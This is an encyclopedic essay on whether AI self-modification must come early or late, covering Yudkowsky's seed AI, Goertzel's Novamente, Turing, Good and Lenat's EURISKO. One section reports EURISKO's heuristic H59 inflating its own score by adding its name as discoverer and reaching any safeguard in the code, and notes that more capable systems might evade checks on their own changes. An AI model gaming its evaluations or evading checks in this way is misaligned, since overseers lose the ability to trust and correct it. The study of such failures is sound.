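# Self-modification as a route to more capable AI: whether it must come early or only after a capable system exists

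## What self-modification means and why its timing was disputed

In artificial intelligence, self-modification means that a system changes the procedures or code by which it thinks, as opposed to the facts it stores. A chess program modifies itself if it rewrites the routine it uses to search for moves, but not if it only records the games it lost. When each improvement of this kind makes the system better at finding the next one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Many people who have expected machines to surpass human intelligence have expected it to happen this way.

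People have not agreed on when self-modification could start, or whether an AI becomes intelligent partly by rewriting itself or must be intelligent before rewriting helps. Around 2000, a small circle of enthusiasts and researchers argued about this, and much of the argument took place on an internet mailing list called SL4.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is the best-known proponent of the early view. It holds that builders should design in self-modification from the start and use it while the system is still primitive, as a way to reach general intelligence. He called such a system "seed AI". LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* describes a program that begins with "minimal intelligence" and reaches human level or beyond by repeatedly rewriting its own source code.

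Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was then designing a system named Novamente, is the best-known proponent of the late view, that self-modification adds little until people have built a fairly intelligent system by other means. He planned to teach Novamente first and let it rewrite itself later. Peter Voss of the company Adaptive AI planned to follow much the same order.

The two positions were closer than this suggests. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making it self-improving and 10% into making it safe. Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, called a self-modifying design "critical" for any AI to become more intelligent than its creators. They disagreed about the order of the work and how soon the self-improving part would become useful.

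### Turing's child machine and Good's ultraintelligent machine

The hope of creating a mind without writing all of it by hand goes back at least to Turing (1950). Turing guessed that a computer would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game, his test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, a rate at which sixty people would need fifty years, and he wanted a quicker method. He proposed programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He pictured the child's brain as a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

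Turing's child machine learns, but it does not redesign itself. A human experimenter guides the redesign from the beginning by teaching one machine, seeing how well it does, and then trying another. Turing compared this procedure to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because a person who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a mutation that will fix it.

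Turing also thought a reasoning machine might use induction to produce some of its own rules for choosing which step to take next. Such a machine has a great many permissible steps at any moment, and the rules for choosing among them make the difference between a brilliant reasoner and a poor one. One of his examples is a rule against using a method once another has proved quicker.

Fifteen years later, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that machines would take over the design work, but only once they were very capable. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that people would build the first one, and would need to understand more about the human brain to do so. Ultraintelligent machines would then design all the later ones. Because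 designing machines is an intellectual activity, they would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

The argument is nearly true by definition. It describes a level of ability at which machines would certainly be better designers than people, but it doesn't settle whether a much weaker machine could start improving itself.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, presents Good's passage alongside two others from the same period. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, and thought that intelligence would start to appear as the machine improved itself and its model of itself. This is close to the early view, since self-improvement comes first and leads to intelligence.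 John von Neumann wrote of a critical size for automata, below which building other automata is a degenerative process and above which each machine can produce others more complex and capable than itself.

Turing had made a similar comparison with nuclear physics. A neutron that enters a small atomic pile causes a disturbance that dies away, while in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds are like the small pile, because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He asked whether anyone could make a machine that behaves like the large one.

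Neither Turing nor von Neumann said how capable a machine would have to be to cross the threshold, and much of the later dispute is about where it lies. Yampolskiy reports one answer, a "Catch 22" in which only a machine of more than human ability could start the process of self-improvement. If so, the early view would be wrong, because self-improvement would be no help in building such a machine.

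### Telling self-modification from learning

Deciding when self-modification should begin requires distinguishing it from ordinary learning, which changes a system's knowledge or skills by a fixed method. A spam filter, for example, may adjust the weights it gives to thousands of words every day, but the formula it uses to adjust them stays the same.

Self-modification is hard to define because all learning changes the machine somehow. Turing raised the paradox of how a machine's rules can change when they should already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only rules "of a rather less pretentious kind", which are valid only for a time, and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Congress can pass and repeal ordinary laws without changing the Constitution. Self-modification in the strong sense would be more like amending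 the Constitution.

In February 2002, Goertzel tried to grade self-modification on SL4 by how deep it goes. A human brain keeps its low-level learning algorithms fixed but learns new high-level ones. An "uber-brain" could also add new neurotransmitters or alter how its neurons conduct. A third kind of brain could rebuild itself at the molecular level and replace its neurons with entirely different structures.

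Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, replied that the human grade was simply learning, or "weak" self-improvement, in which a powerful, unchanging improver works on a growing store of knowledge. In human culture, each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire, but the brain that acquires it stays the same. In the two deeper grades, the improver itself improves. Culture grew exponentially, but it had a capable brain behind it from the start, so Yudkowsky cautioned that an AI with a feeble improver might not grow as fast in its early stages.

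Christian Szegedy, writing from the University of Bonn, doubted that the grades meant anything precise. Almost any reasonably rich computing system is universal, which means that it can compute whatever any other computer can. In the same thread, Szegedy (2002) pointed out that the grades could therefore differ only in efficiency. Proving such a difference would require showing that some task cannot run faster than a certain speed on a given system, which is close to impossible for most tasks. The objection weakens Goertzel's hope of a mathematical theory. It matters less to the practical dispute, because both camps were worried about efficiency, since an improvement that takes too long to find is useless.

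The following month Goertzel set out a more careful scheme in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*. He treated a computer system as a stack of five levels. From the bottom up they are:

1. the hardware
2. the operating system
3. the programming language
4. the AI program
5. the easily changed parts of the AI program

An intelligent change at a lower level of the stack tends to alter more of the levels above it. For example, Novamente makes a fifth-level change when it edits a procedure it has learned while its source code stays fixed. Editing the source code itself is a fourth-level change and affects more of the system.

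Goertzel also sorted changes by what they alter. The most common is a change of state, which he called "noetic." The contents of the system's memory shift, and it achieves its goals a little better. A change of dynamics alters the regular way one state leads to the next, as when a person learns a new way of thinking. A change of basic components, which he called "substructural," is like adding a chip to a brain that does arithmetic and algebra at high speed.

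He was not satisfied with the last of these. A new thinking skill also lets a person do things that were impossible before, so the chip seemed to differ from it mainly in degree. He kept the idea because any finite system with fixed components must eventually hit a ceiling on its intelligence. That is a reason to expect deep self-modification at some point, but not to expect it early.

By 2011 Goertzel had concluded that the line between self-modification and learning was fuzzy by nature. In *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, he compares two imaginary systems. One has ten thinking processes written into its architecture. The other has only a simple layer for running software agents, which its builders load with ten agents that do the same work. If each system makes the same improvement to one of its ten, the first has changed its own infrastructure,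 while the second has merely learned something.

OpenCog, the system Goertzel was working on by then, was a real example. Its inference process, which draws conclusions from the system's stored knowledge, could be written either in C++, which OpenCog could not yet alter, or as a "schema", a small program that OpenCog could change through learning. Under a planned extension, OpenCog would read its own C++ code, reason about it, write a better version and recompile itself. Most people would call this self-modification, but they would regard an edit to the schema with the same effect as learning. Goertzel thought the system would "not really" be doing anything fundamentally different in the two cases.

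His way out was to make self-programming, his word for self-modification here, a matter of degree. For a feature x of a system and a period of time T:

**self-programming(x; T) = amount of learning about(x; T) × intelligence-criticality(x; T)**

The amount of learning is how far x has changed in a way that goes with higher intelligence. One could estimate it by comparing similar systems in which x did and did not change that way. Intelligence-criticality is the extent to which changes in x help predict changes in the system's intelligence. Learning the street plan of a town scores low on intelligence-criticality, since little else in the system's thinking depends on the streets. A modest improvement to the system's inference process scores high, and equally high whether the process is implemented in C++ or as schema. Nobody can calculate either quantity for a working system, because both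 rest on a formal measure of general intelligence that Goertzel did not regard as a practical test.

If he is right, self-modification begins gradually, as a system's learning starts to change the features that matter most to its intelligence, and its designers may not notice. The remaining dispute is whether to direct the system's learning at those features early or late, and whether doing so requires special mechanisms. OpenCog was designed on the assumption that the ordinary learning mechanisms would be enough. Goertzel called this the key question and left it open.

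Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) used a stricter definition in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*. Under their definition, a system programs itself only when it composes new executable programs from the actions available to it. Adjusting an existing program's parameters does not count, however much the behaviour changes. At the first of their three levels, a system combines the actions it already has. At the second, it also creates new basic actions, and at the third, it changes the principles by which it does both. "Early self-modification" therefore covers a good deal more in Goertzel's usage than in theirs.

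### What rewriting requires

Goertzel's 2002 paper argues briefly for the late view, starting with an AI that would be easy to build with unlimited computing power. The system's memory has two parts. A "current program" runs the system, while a "metaprogram" records the system's history and searches every possible program up to some enormous length. It looks for a simple program that would probably have achieved the system's goals had the system followed it in the past. That program takes control until the metaprogram finds a better one. The idea comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, and Goertzel estimated that it could be written in a few hundred lines of code.

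No real computer could run it, and more efficient search helps only somewhat. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and recombination instead of trying them all, took days on the hardware of the time for moderately complex problems. Goertzel thought millennia might be an optimistic estimate for a real system with complex goals.

A practical self-modifying AI keeps the two-part structure but needs a much better metaprogram and a current program that is already good at something. A program picked at random would not generate "even remotely interesting data" for the metaprogram to learn from. He thinks both parts come only after a huge amount of design and engineering of a different kind.

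This rules out blind search from nothing, but it does not refute Yudkowsky, whose 80% for general intelligence shows that he never proposed starting from nothing. It also leaves open how good the first current program has to be.

Thórisson and colleagues make points that support both sides. A system that can reprogram itself can go wrong in more ways than a conventional one, and without powerful principles to guide the changes it may well do worse, which favours waiting. But they also doubt that hand-coding can reach human-level general intelligence, and that builders can take an architecture designed without the means for a system to manage its own knowledge and successfully add them later. These doubts favour designing for self-modification from the outset, even if it does little for years.

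Yampolskiy's example of a program that speeds up other programs shows how self-modification can fall short of recursive self-improvement. Run on its own code, such a program might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second (the figures are illustrative), and after a few more rounds it would find nothing left to improve. The gains run out because each round makes the program faster but no better at discovering new kinds of improvement. For early self-modification to work, some of the first gains must make the program better at finding further improvements.

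### Why the order matters for risk

The timing also affects how much warning people would get. In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message about the stages of his own design, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a "hard takeoff" as self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. He thought it would probably begin once the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before it equalled a human. For safety planning, he made the more pessimistic assumption that a takeoff could conceivably begin even in the first stage, while the system's self-modification was still unintelligent. He therefore held that the work of making the AI safe should be finished before a takeoff starts, and that at the very least certain safeguards had to be in place by then.

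On those assumptions, a small project could quickly go from an unimpressive program to a superhuman one, and outsiders would have had little reason to pay attention beforehand. If the late view is right, people will first have a fairly intelligent system that they can talk to, test and observe before deciding whether to let it rewrite itself.

Goertzel (2010) returned to the subject in a post titled *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He attributed to the institute the argument that an advanced AI without a provably safe design would probably have a hard takeoff, and would then probably become a superhuman system out of harmony with human values. He granted that the reasoning made sense if one accepted the premises, but said that he did not accept them. He also noted that he was one of the institute's advisers.

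Capability could still rise quickly under the late view. *New Novamente team members sought* (Goertzel, 2002), an appeal for collaborators, described the finished Novamente as "a seed AI capable of initiating a hard takeoff". Goertzel expected the capable system to come first, but once it could rewrite itself, its capability might rise as fast as anything Yudkowsky had in mind. How much safer the late order is then depends on how long people study the system before they let it start modifying itself, and the late view does not specify how long that should be.

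## EURISKO: a program that rewrote its own rules from the start

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived EURISKO in 1976, more than twenty years before the arguments on SL4. The program was meant to improve its own methods. It won a national wargame tournament twice and later ran out of useful things to do, so believers in early self-modification and sceptics have both cited it since.

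### AM, which could not change its own methods

EURISKO grew out of Lenat's doctoral project, AM (Automated Mathematician). AM started with elementary ideas about sets and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. It stored each concept as a record with named slots. One slot held a definition, a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of the concept. AM made new concepts mostly by altering and combining these definitions. It chose its next task from an agenda, a list of tasks rated by the reasons for doing them.

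Ken Haase of MIT, who later reimplemented parts of AM and EURISKO, retraces AM's best-known run in *Discovery Systems* (1987). AM loosened its test for whether two lists are equal and got a test for whether they are the same size. A heuristic named CANONIZE then looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same size equal, and found one by replacing every element with the symbol T. Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers". Addition and multiplication followed. Another heuristic singled out the numbers with exactly two factors, the primes. Restricting addition to primes led AM to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

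Then AM slowed down, because its new concepts required new heuristics that it could not create. It was doing ordinary learning, adding concepts while its methods stayed fixed. Lenat's remedy was to make heuristics another subject for the program to explore.

### How EURISKO changed a rule

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program in which almost everything is a "unit" with slots, including weapons in a game, operations on sets and heuristics. Heuristics work on units, so they can examine, alter and create one another. EURISKO therefore needed no separate class of rules for changing rules.

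Units carried scores from 0 to 1000. The unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a wargame, had two. "Worth" measured how useful energy guns were on a ship, and it fell as simulated battles showed that enough armour made ships immune to them. "MyWorth" measured how useful the unit had been to EURISKO's explorations. It dropped from 500 to 400 after the program spent time on analogies between energy guns and other weapons, with little result.

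The program ran in three nested loops. It picked a topic, such as games or number theory, then a task from that topic's agenda, and then the heuristics that might help with the task. After each task, it recorded how long the task took and which rules had succeeded. It put some failed tasks back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help them succeed.

Lenat gives an example in which EURISKO changed a heuristic that he calls H12:

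1. H12 had often been successful. Another heuristic, which recommends generalising any operator with a good record, put a task on the agenda to generalise H12.
2. When the task came up, a further heuristic found that H12's quick test of relevance joined its conditions with AND. It made a copy, H12′, with OR in place of AND.
3. H12′ passed the quick test much more often, but it turned out to be truly relevant no more often than before, and the test ran no faster. EURISKO deleted it.
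4. EURISKO then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One ruled out replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. Another ruled out generalising the quick test at all.
5. Most of these were too sweeping, so the program gave each only some chance of being followed and kept records of how it performed. The rule about AND and a variant of the rule about the quick test became permanent.

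The change to H12 was worthless, but the program ended up with better rules for changing rules, which is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known results came from *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a wargame in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules were more than a hundred pages long, and a ship had about fifty parameters. Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game to EURISKO.

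He also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to those most entrants would bring. EURISKO varied the fleet and simulated battles lasting 2 to 30 minutes each. After a battle, it compared the two fleets and wrote rules that would have favoured the winner's design. It checked these rules against past battles, and if several fit those battles, it ran new ones to choose among the rules. The variations were random at first, but the rules gradually came to guide them.

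The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire, and the enemy lost about 5 of its 20. After five exchanges the enemy had none left. The fleet also included a tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat had been one side's only survivor.

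The fleet won the national tournament in July 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. According to LessWrong's wiki, the changes came only a week before the contest, and the organisers later told Lenat that they would cancel the event if he entered again.

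The second win is better evidence than the first that EURISKO's self-made rules were useful. The new regulations made many of the 1981 designs illegal or useless, but most of the program's general heuristics about the game still held, such as that the right choice is usually close to an extreme but not at it. But most of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. For example, under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO's ships needed 99 crew and carried 101, so the first hit made no difference.

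Lenat credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. The program ran for 1,300 hours of computer time, and roughly every twelve hours he reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. In his view, neither could have won alone. The tournaments therefore show what a self-modifying program could do when a capable person helped judge its modifications, which is not enough to support the early view.

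### Other subjects, and EURISKO's own code

Results in other domains varied. In mathematics, EURISKO started with about 200 concepts and considered another thousand in about 500 hours. About 200 of the additional concepts were interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new types of slot, but it produced no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. In chip design, it found a simple three-dimensional device that computes two logical functions at once. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

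The programming trial was the most relevant because EURISKO worked on itself. About half of its functions had units describing them. It found that EQ, one of Lisp's equality tests, is a stricter and faster relative of another, EQUAL, and tried swapping them in its own code. Most swaps from EQUAL to EQ introduced bugs and most from EQ to EQUAL were useless, but a few swaps were improvements.

Lenat had also stored EURISKO's control loops as units so that the program could rewrite them. Every attempt led to bugs, which he blamed partly on its "inadequate mastery of programming". In terms of the five-level stack that Goertzel later described, EURISKO could usefully change the easily changed parts of the program but rarely the code underneath. To improve that code reliably, it would first have had to be a competent programmer, as the late view predicts.

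### Rules that captured their own scores

Each unit had a slot recording what had created it. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* reports that these slots all contained Lenat's name at first, and that the names of heuristics replaced it in more and more of them. Being credited in this way could raise a heuristic's score.

One of the first heuristics EURISKO made, H59, quickly rose to a Worth of 999, nearly the maximum. Lenat watched it closely to find out why, and saw that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent, because heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code and so could reach any safeguard Lenat put there. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

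Another heuristic directed the program to eliminate every machine-made heuristic. By luck, the program eliminated this heuristic as one of the first, which solved the problem.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) treats failures like H59's as a warning for any system that revises its own standards of judgment. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) concludes that sustained self-improvement depends on sound ways to evaluate and check changes. Waiting for a more intelligent system would not by itself remove the problem, because such a system might be better at judging its own changes but also better at evading the checks on them.

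### Why the programs appeared to work

Lenat and John Seely Brown argued in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984) that AM succeeded because Lisp and mathematics fit together unusually well. Lenat's 1983 paper follows the same reasoning. For example, AM's definition of a set of sets checks that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in that code defines a list of lists, another sensible concept. Many useful mathematical ideas are only a small edit apart in Lisp, so a program that makes small edits will often find them.

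The advantage faded as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. The problem was worse for heuristics from the start, because each had one slot for its conditions and one for its actions, and many of these slots contained more than a page of code. Changing this code almost always produced useless rules.

Lenat divided this code among dozens of specialised slots. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small edits began to produce valuable heuristics again. The redesign took about six years and people did most of it, which supports the late view's emphasis on building a good base system. But EURISKO had begun to help, defining a new kind of slot for about every seven heuristics it found.

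In an earlier memo, *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) calls Lenat and Brown's explanation correct but incomplete. Multiplication was only one edit away from AM's starting concepts, and finding a number's divisors only five, so exhaustive search would eventually have reached both. Haase argues that AM's achievement was to form intermediate concepts that let it recognise which results were interesting, and that to keep making discoveries, such a program must produce concepts that its own methods can work on. CANONIZE could not work on the numbers it had produced because it recognised only a few simple changes to lists, and AM used it only once.

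Haase also thought that a discovery program must eventually examine and change its own search, because the search becomes less effective as the program accumulates concepts. This is a reason to build in self-modification before the program stalls.

### Criticism of the reports, and the recovered code

Other researchers found it hard to tell how much of this AM had really done. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program to illustrate a wider fault in AI research, which was that people built large, impressive-looking programs without clearly stating the theory in them. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance, which left other researchers little to build on. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said AM behaved successfully but failed as a method, because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded or failed.

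Haase partly answered this complaint. His program, Cyrano, also got from set theory to numbers, so this kind of discovery did not depend on a peculiarity of Lenat's code. But he found that Lenat had supplied part of the meaning of AM's most famous step by naming the rows of Ts "Numbers".

For decades nobody could check the code of AM and EURISKO. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame recounts finding it in November 2023 in SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford files. A password had protected the files until Lenat died earlier that year. Another enthusiast, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, which gives instructions for running the program on a modern version of its original Lisp system.

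EURISKO therefore existed and still runs, but neither enthusiast reports repeating the Traveller work or any other of Lenat's results. The code alone could not reproduce the tournament runs, because Lenat's regular editing was part of them. It would be more useful to switch off EURISKO's ability to alter heuristics and see how much worse it does. *Beyond Fixed Representations* recommends tests of this kind rather than relying on an observer's impression that something new has emerged.

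### The bootstrap fallacy

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that by the time of the SL4 debate, a fairly strong following in AI and cognitive science regarded the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as a mistake, the "bootstrap fallacy", because decades of attempts had stalled at a disappointingly low level. AM and EURISKO were the usual examples of this failure because they had come closest to working.

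J. Storrs Hall agreed that the dictum held for many programs, but asked whether it must hold for all of them. He called the ability to improve without limit "universality". A faster computer doesn't provide it, and human-level intelligence might not either. People might build a machine as intelligent as themselves even if neither they nor the machine could improve indefinitely.

Hall gives three main arguments that universality is impossible. First, every known animal is limited in what it can learn, and individual people also settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. Second, attempts since the 1950s to build general learners have failed. Third, a learner needs a bias towards some kinds of answer to make progress, but a bias that speeds up learning in one area limits it in others.

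His replies vary in strength. One is that Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction can find any regularity in any data, and there is no known obstacle to ever better approximations of it. Another is that evolution searches and builds on what it finds, much as AM did, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. Since it did not, some technique must keep the search manageable as complexity grows. This is his most encouraging argument for the early view, because evolution started without intelligence, although it took an enormous amount of time.

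Hall was most persuaded by the example of the scientific community. Individual scientists get stuck in their ways and die, but science as a whole replaces its basic assumptions and keeps learning, with no apparent limit. A machine of human-level intelligence could in principle be copied to form such a community, so Hall concluded that unlimited improvement must be possible. The argument is good evidence against a low limit on knowledge. It is less relevant to self-modification, because scientific progress is only weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense.

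Hall did not accept the bootstrap fallacy as a universal law, but his conclusion was close to the view that self-modification must wait for a capable system. He thought AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists, and form a community, before they could improve without limit. He also expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but that part of his case depended on the technology of 2007, when automatic programming was one of AI's least developed fields.

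### A dropped design or a lack of knowledge

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) thought researchers had wrongly treated EURISKO as a failed theory of intelligence when they could have treated it as a useful component. He allowed that reports of AM and EURISKO may have been mildly exaggerated, but called their results significant and unprecedented. He was surprised that later programs made almost no use of self-modifying heuristics built from small parts, even to tune other systems. He guessed that researchers left EURISKO alone because its source code was not open and its design was too complex to rebuild in an afternoon. In his own plans, self-modification would belong to a larger mind with many other working parts, so EURISKO's stalling did not count heavily against them. He was still defending EURISKO's importance in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin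 Hanson.

On the late view, EURISKO could change its rules but knew too little to keep finding good changes. People had to enter concepts and starting heuristics by hand for every new subject. According to LessWrong's wiki, this limitation led Lenat to start Cyc, a vast database of common-sense knowledge. He originally meant Cyc to supply EURISKO with general knowledge, which fits the late view that a system should be capable before it modifies itself. But as Yudkowsky noted, Cyc apparently did not reuse EURISKO's ideas, so the project never tested whether more knowledge would have let EURISKO keep finding good changes.

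## Yudkowsky's seed AI: self-modification from the first primitive version

Yudkowsky considered EURISKO the best existing example of a seed AI, and he wanted to build a far more general one. He worked out his design in a series of documents between 1998 and 2002, changing his mind about how people should build the AI and how soon it should start modifying itself.

The series began on 7 September 1998, when Yudkowsky (1998) announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, then about half finished, to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology. In a message the next year, he said he had invented the term "seed AI". He expected such an AI to keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of its hardware or could develop nanotechnology, the building of molecular-scale machines.

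Yudkowsky (2000) announced a second version with the line "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." That version became *General Intelligence and Seed AI* in 2001. In 2002, he reworked the theory for an academic book as *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*.

### The 1999 plan

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, described a route from ordinary software to superhuman AI. He wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared nanotechnological weapons would wipe out humanity first. He thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so he proposed to start an industry. Programmers would adopt a free AI architecture because it made their work cheaper. Their improvements would build up until a research team could turn the result into a seed AI.

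He named the architecture Aicore and planned a programming language, Flare, to go with it. The main stages were:

1. In Aicore One, programmers would write a module for each subject, such as cash flow or source code. A module would let the system represent the subject, notice simple facts about it, understand what purposes they served, and invent designs to achieve a goal. Programmers would label the parts by hand so that modules could work together.
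2. With Aicore Two, AIs around the world would swap heuristics and other discoveries through a shared pool.
3. Modules that understood programs would then make possible a "self-optimizing compiler". A compiler translates a program from the language people write into the machine's own code. This one would translate in both directions, and because Aicore is itself a program, it could read and speed up its own code.
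4. In Aicore Three, the AI would learn for itself how to connect its modules. Programmers would document its code in a form it could understand, and it might replace much of that code with its own versions.
5. Researchers would finally build Elisson, the seed AI from *Coding a Transhuman AI*. They would explain every level of its design to it, including the reasoning behind the design, and give it better thinking as a goal.

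Yudkowsky credited the compiler idea to Dan Clemmensen and described programs that can process themselves as a key step. But he did not expect the compiler, or even Aicore Three, to produce a completely new design. The AI might know all kinds of coding tricks and still be unable to do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation.

This order is closer to the late view than Yudkowsky's reputation suggests. Aicore One would be able to improve itself at least as much as EURISKO could, but it would not be able to alter its own architecture or learn new subjects independently. He accepted these gaps because an AI that is not a seed AI is "considerably easier" to build. Full self-modification would come near the end, after years of work by a large community of programmers.

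He also doubted that primitive self-improvers would get far by themselves. The shared pool would apply a vast amount of computing power to small pieces of code, but with no more intelligence than one local AI. He wondered whether it would find all the easy improvements in the first two days and nothing interesting afterwards.

For the last stage, Yudkowsky argued that an AI with full self-understanding would be only a short step from inventing new designs. He reasoned that a massive search through all possible designs would find them in theory, so a self-modifying mind that understands search should find them in practice. This is the weakest step in the plan because, as Goertzel later objected, a search that must succeed eventually may still take far too long.

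### The primitive mind that had to come first

By 2002 Yudkowsky had replaced the industry with a single mind that would help to build itself. In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky argued that general intelligence has no single essence. It comes from many specialised parts that depend on one another, on five levels:

- code, which corresponds to neurons in a brain
- sensory modalities, systems like vision that find features in raw input
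- concepts, which a mind abstracts from experience in its modalities
- thoughts, which are structures of concepts
- deliberation, in which sequences of thoughts solve problems

According to Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long companion work on safety, the modalities are the only level that programmers would implement directly in code. The programmers could give the AI some skeletal concepts and skills, but the AI would have to fill these out through experience and practice on problems.

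Human ancestors had very complex brains long before they had general intelligence. Yudkowsky wanted an AI project to work in the opposite order. Programmers would build a crude version of every necessary part, get the parts to work together as "a complete but imbecilic mind", and then elaborate them. The project therefore needed a working system with all five levels before self-modification could help much. He called building that system "a heroic feat in itself", and most of the paper is about how to do it.

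Yudkowsky said explicitly that seed AI did not avoid this work. Its benefits would begin only once there was some intelligence to use, and he described recursive self-improvement as a consequence of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

Yudkowsky and Goertzel differed over how good the base system had to be. Yudkowsky distinguished "prehuman" AI, which has some mind-like behaviour, from "infrahuman" AI, which has the same basic character as human intelligence but is much weaker. He thought a sensible test of the infrahuman level was whether people talking to the AI recognised a mind at the other end. He thought the project should have the AI work on itself as soon as the whole system had any intelligence, however primitive, rather than wait for the infrahuman level.

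One of his correspondents had already objected that there was something circular and empty about improving code to become better at improving code. Yudkowsky replied in 1999 that the AI would have separate modules for analysing causes, combining designs and handling heuristics, rather than a single code improver, and that improving these modules would help with many abilities besides programming. Such an AI is less open to the objection than a self-optimizing compiler, because a better grasp of cause and effect might let it find new kinds of improvement.

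### A sense for code

Yudkowsky thought human programmers were handicapped because people never evolved a specialised brain system for programming, which was not a common task for their ancestors. He compared a programmer to a blind painter painting a picture one pixel at a time.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, proposed a sense for code that would work much like the visual cortex. Vision begins with small contrasts, such as the one at the edge of a knife, and builds up to larger features. A codic cortex would begin with small facts about code, for example that an instruction uses a memory address without checking that it is valid. It would build up to larger structures such as loops and search procedures, and perhaps to qualities such as modularity or elegance. The AI might simulate each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones to get a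 statistical picture of what the line does.

Yudkowsky used a tic-tac-toe program as an example. A person reads it line by line and builds an argument about what the whole program will do. Unless the program is very small, the person loses track and starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it does. An AI with a codic cortex would perceive the code and its larger features together, up to the limits of its working memory.

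The codic cortex would perceive code, not write it. To write a tic-tac-toe program, the rest of the mind would first use those perceptions to form a concept of the game, then imagine a program to fit the concept. For this reason, Yudkowsky did not count an optimizing compiler as a codic cortex. He also thought any sensory system was useless by itself, which is partly why he wanted a complete mind, however crude, before anything else.

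In 2002 Yudkowsky argued that an AI with a codic cortex, a sense for perceiving code, might surpass people at programming before it reached human-level general intelligence. Much of the case for early self-modification depends on this claim. If programming skill requires general ability, a primitive AI will program poorly and be dangerous to trust with its own code, as EURISKO was. If a special sense can supply much of the skill, self-modification can become useful sooner. Yudkowsky had no working example, and he described what a codic cortex should perceive in much more detail than how to build one.

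### From small repairs to redesign

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky expected an AI's first contributions to be modest. A weak AI can understand only small parts of any complicated system, including itself, so it would start with small components and simple measures of success that the programmers supplied. It might still be useful for this work, because people find it boring and computers can carry out long sequences of simple steps quickly.

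He divided the shift in work from people to the AI into four stages, which he called epochs:

| Epoch | What the AI contributes | What the programmers contribute |
|---|---|---|
| First | At most the kind of speed-up that an optimizing compiler provides | All improvements to the design |
| Second | Improvements to a handful of components, too few to speed up the project much | Nearly all progress; their larger improvements occasionally lead the AI to find more |
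| Third | A significant share of the work, perhaps including some that the AI needs to keep functioning | Almost all of the creativity behind overall progress |
| Fourth | Roughly the same kinds of improvement that people make | Better improvements, or more of them |

Yudkowsky described the AI's understanding of code on a separate scale. At first it could change code only in ways that left the underlying method the same. Next it would grasp simple purposes, such as what two different ways of storing the same list have in common. Later it could connect a particular algorithm to a measure of usefulness, such as how quickly the right concept comes to mind, and so invent and test alternatives. Finally, it could connect its idea of intelligence, through its own thinking, to its source code. It could then invent a mental process that contributed to intelligence in a new way and fit it into the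 system. He warned that an AI able to invent algorithms would not necessarily invent better ones than the programmers had.

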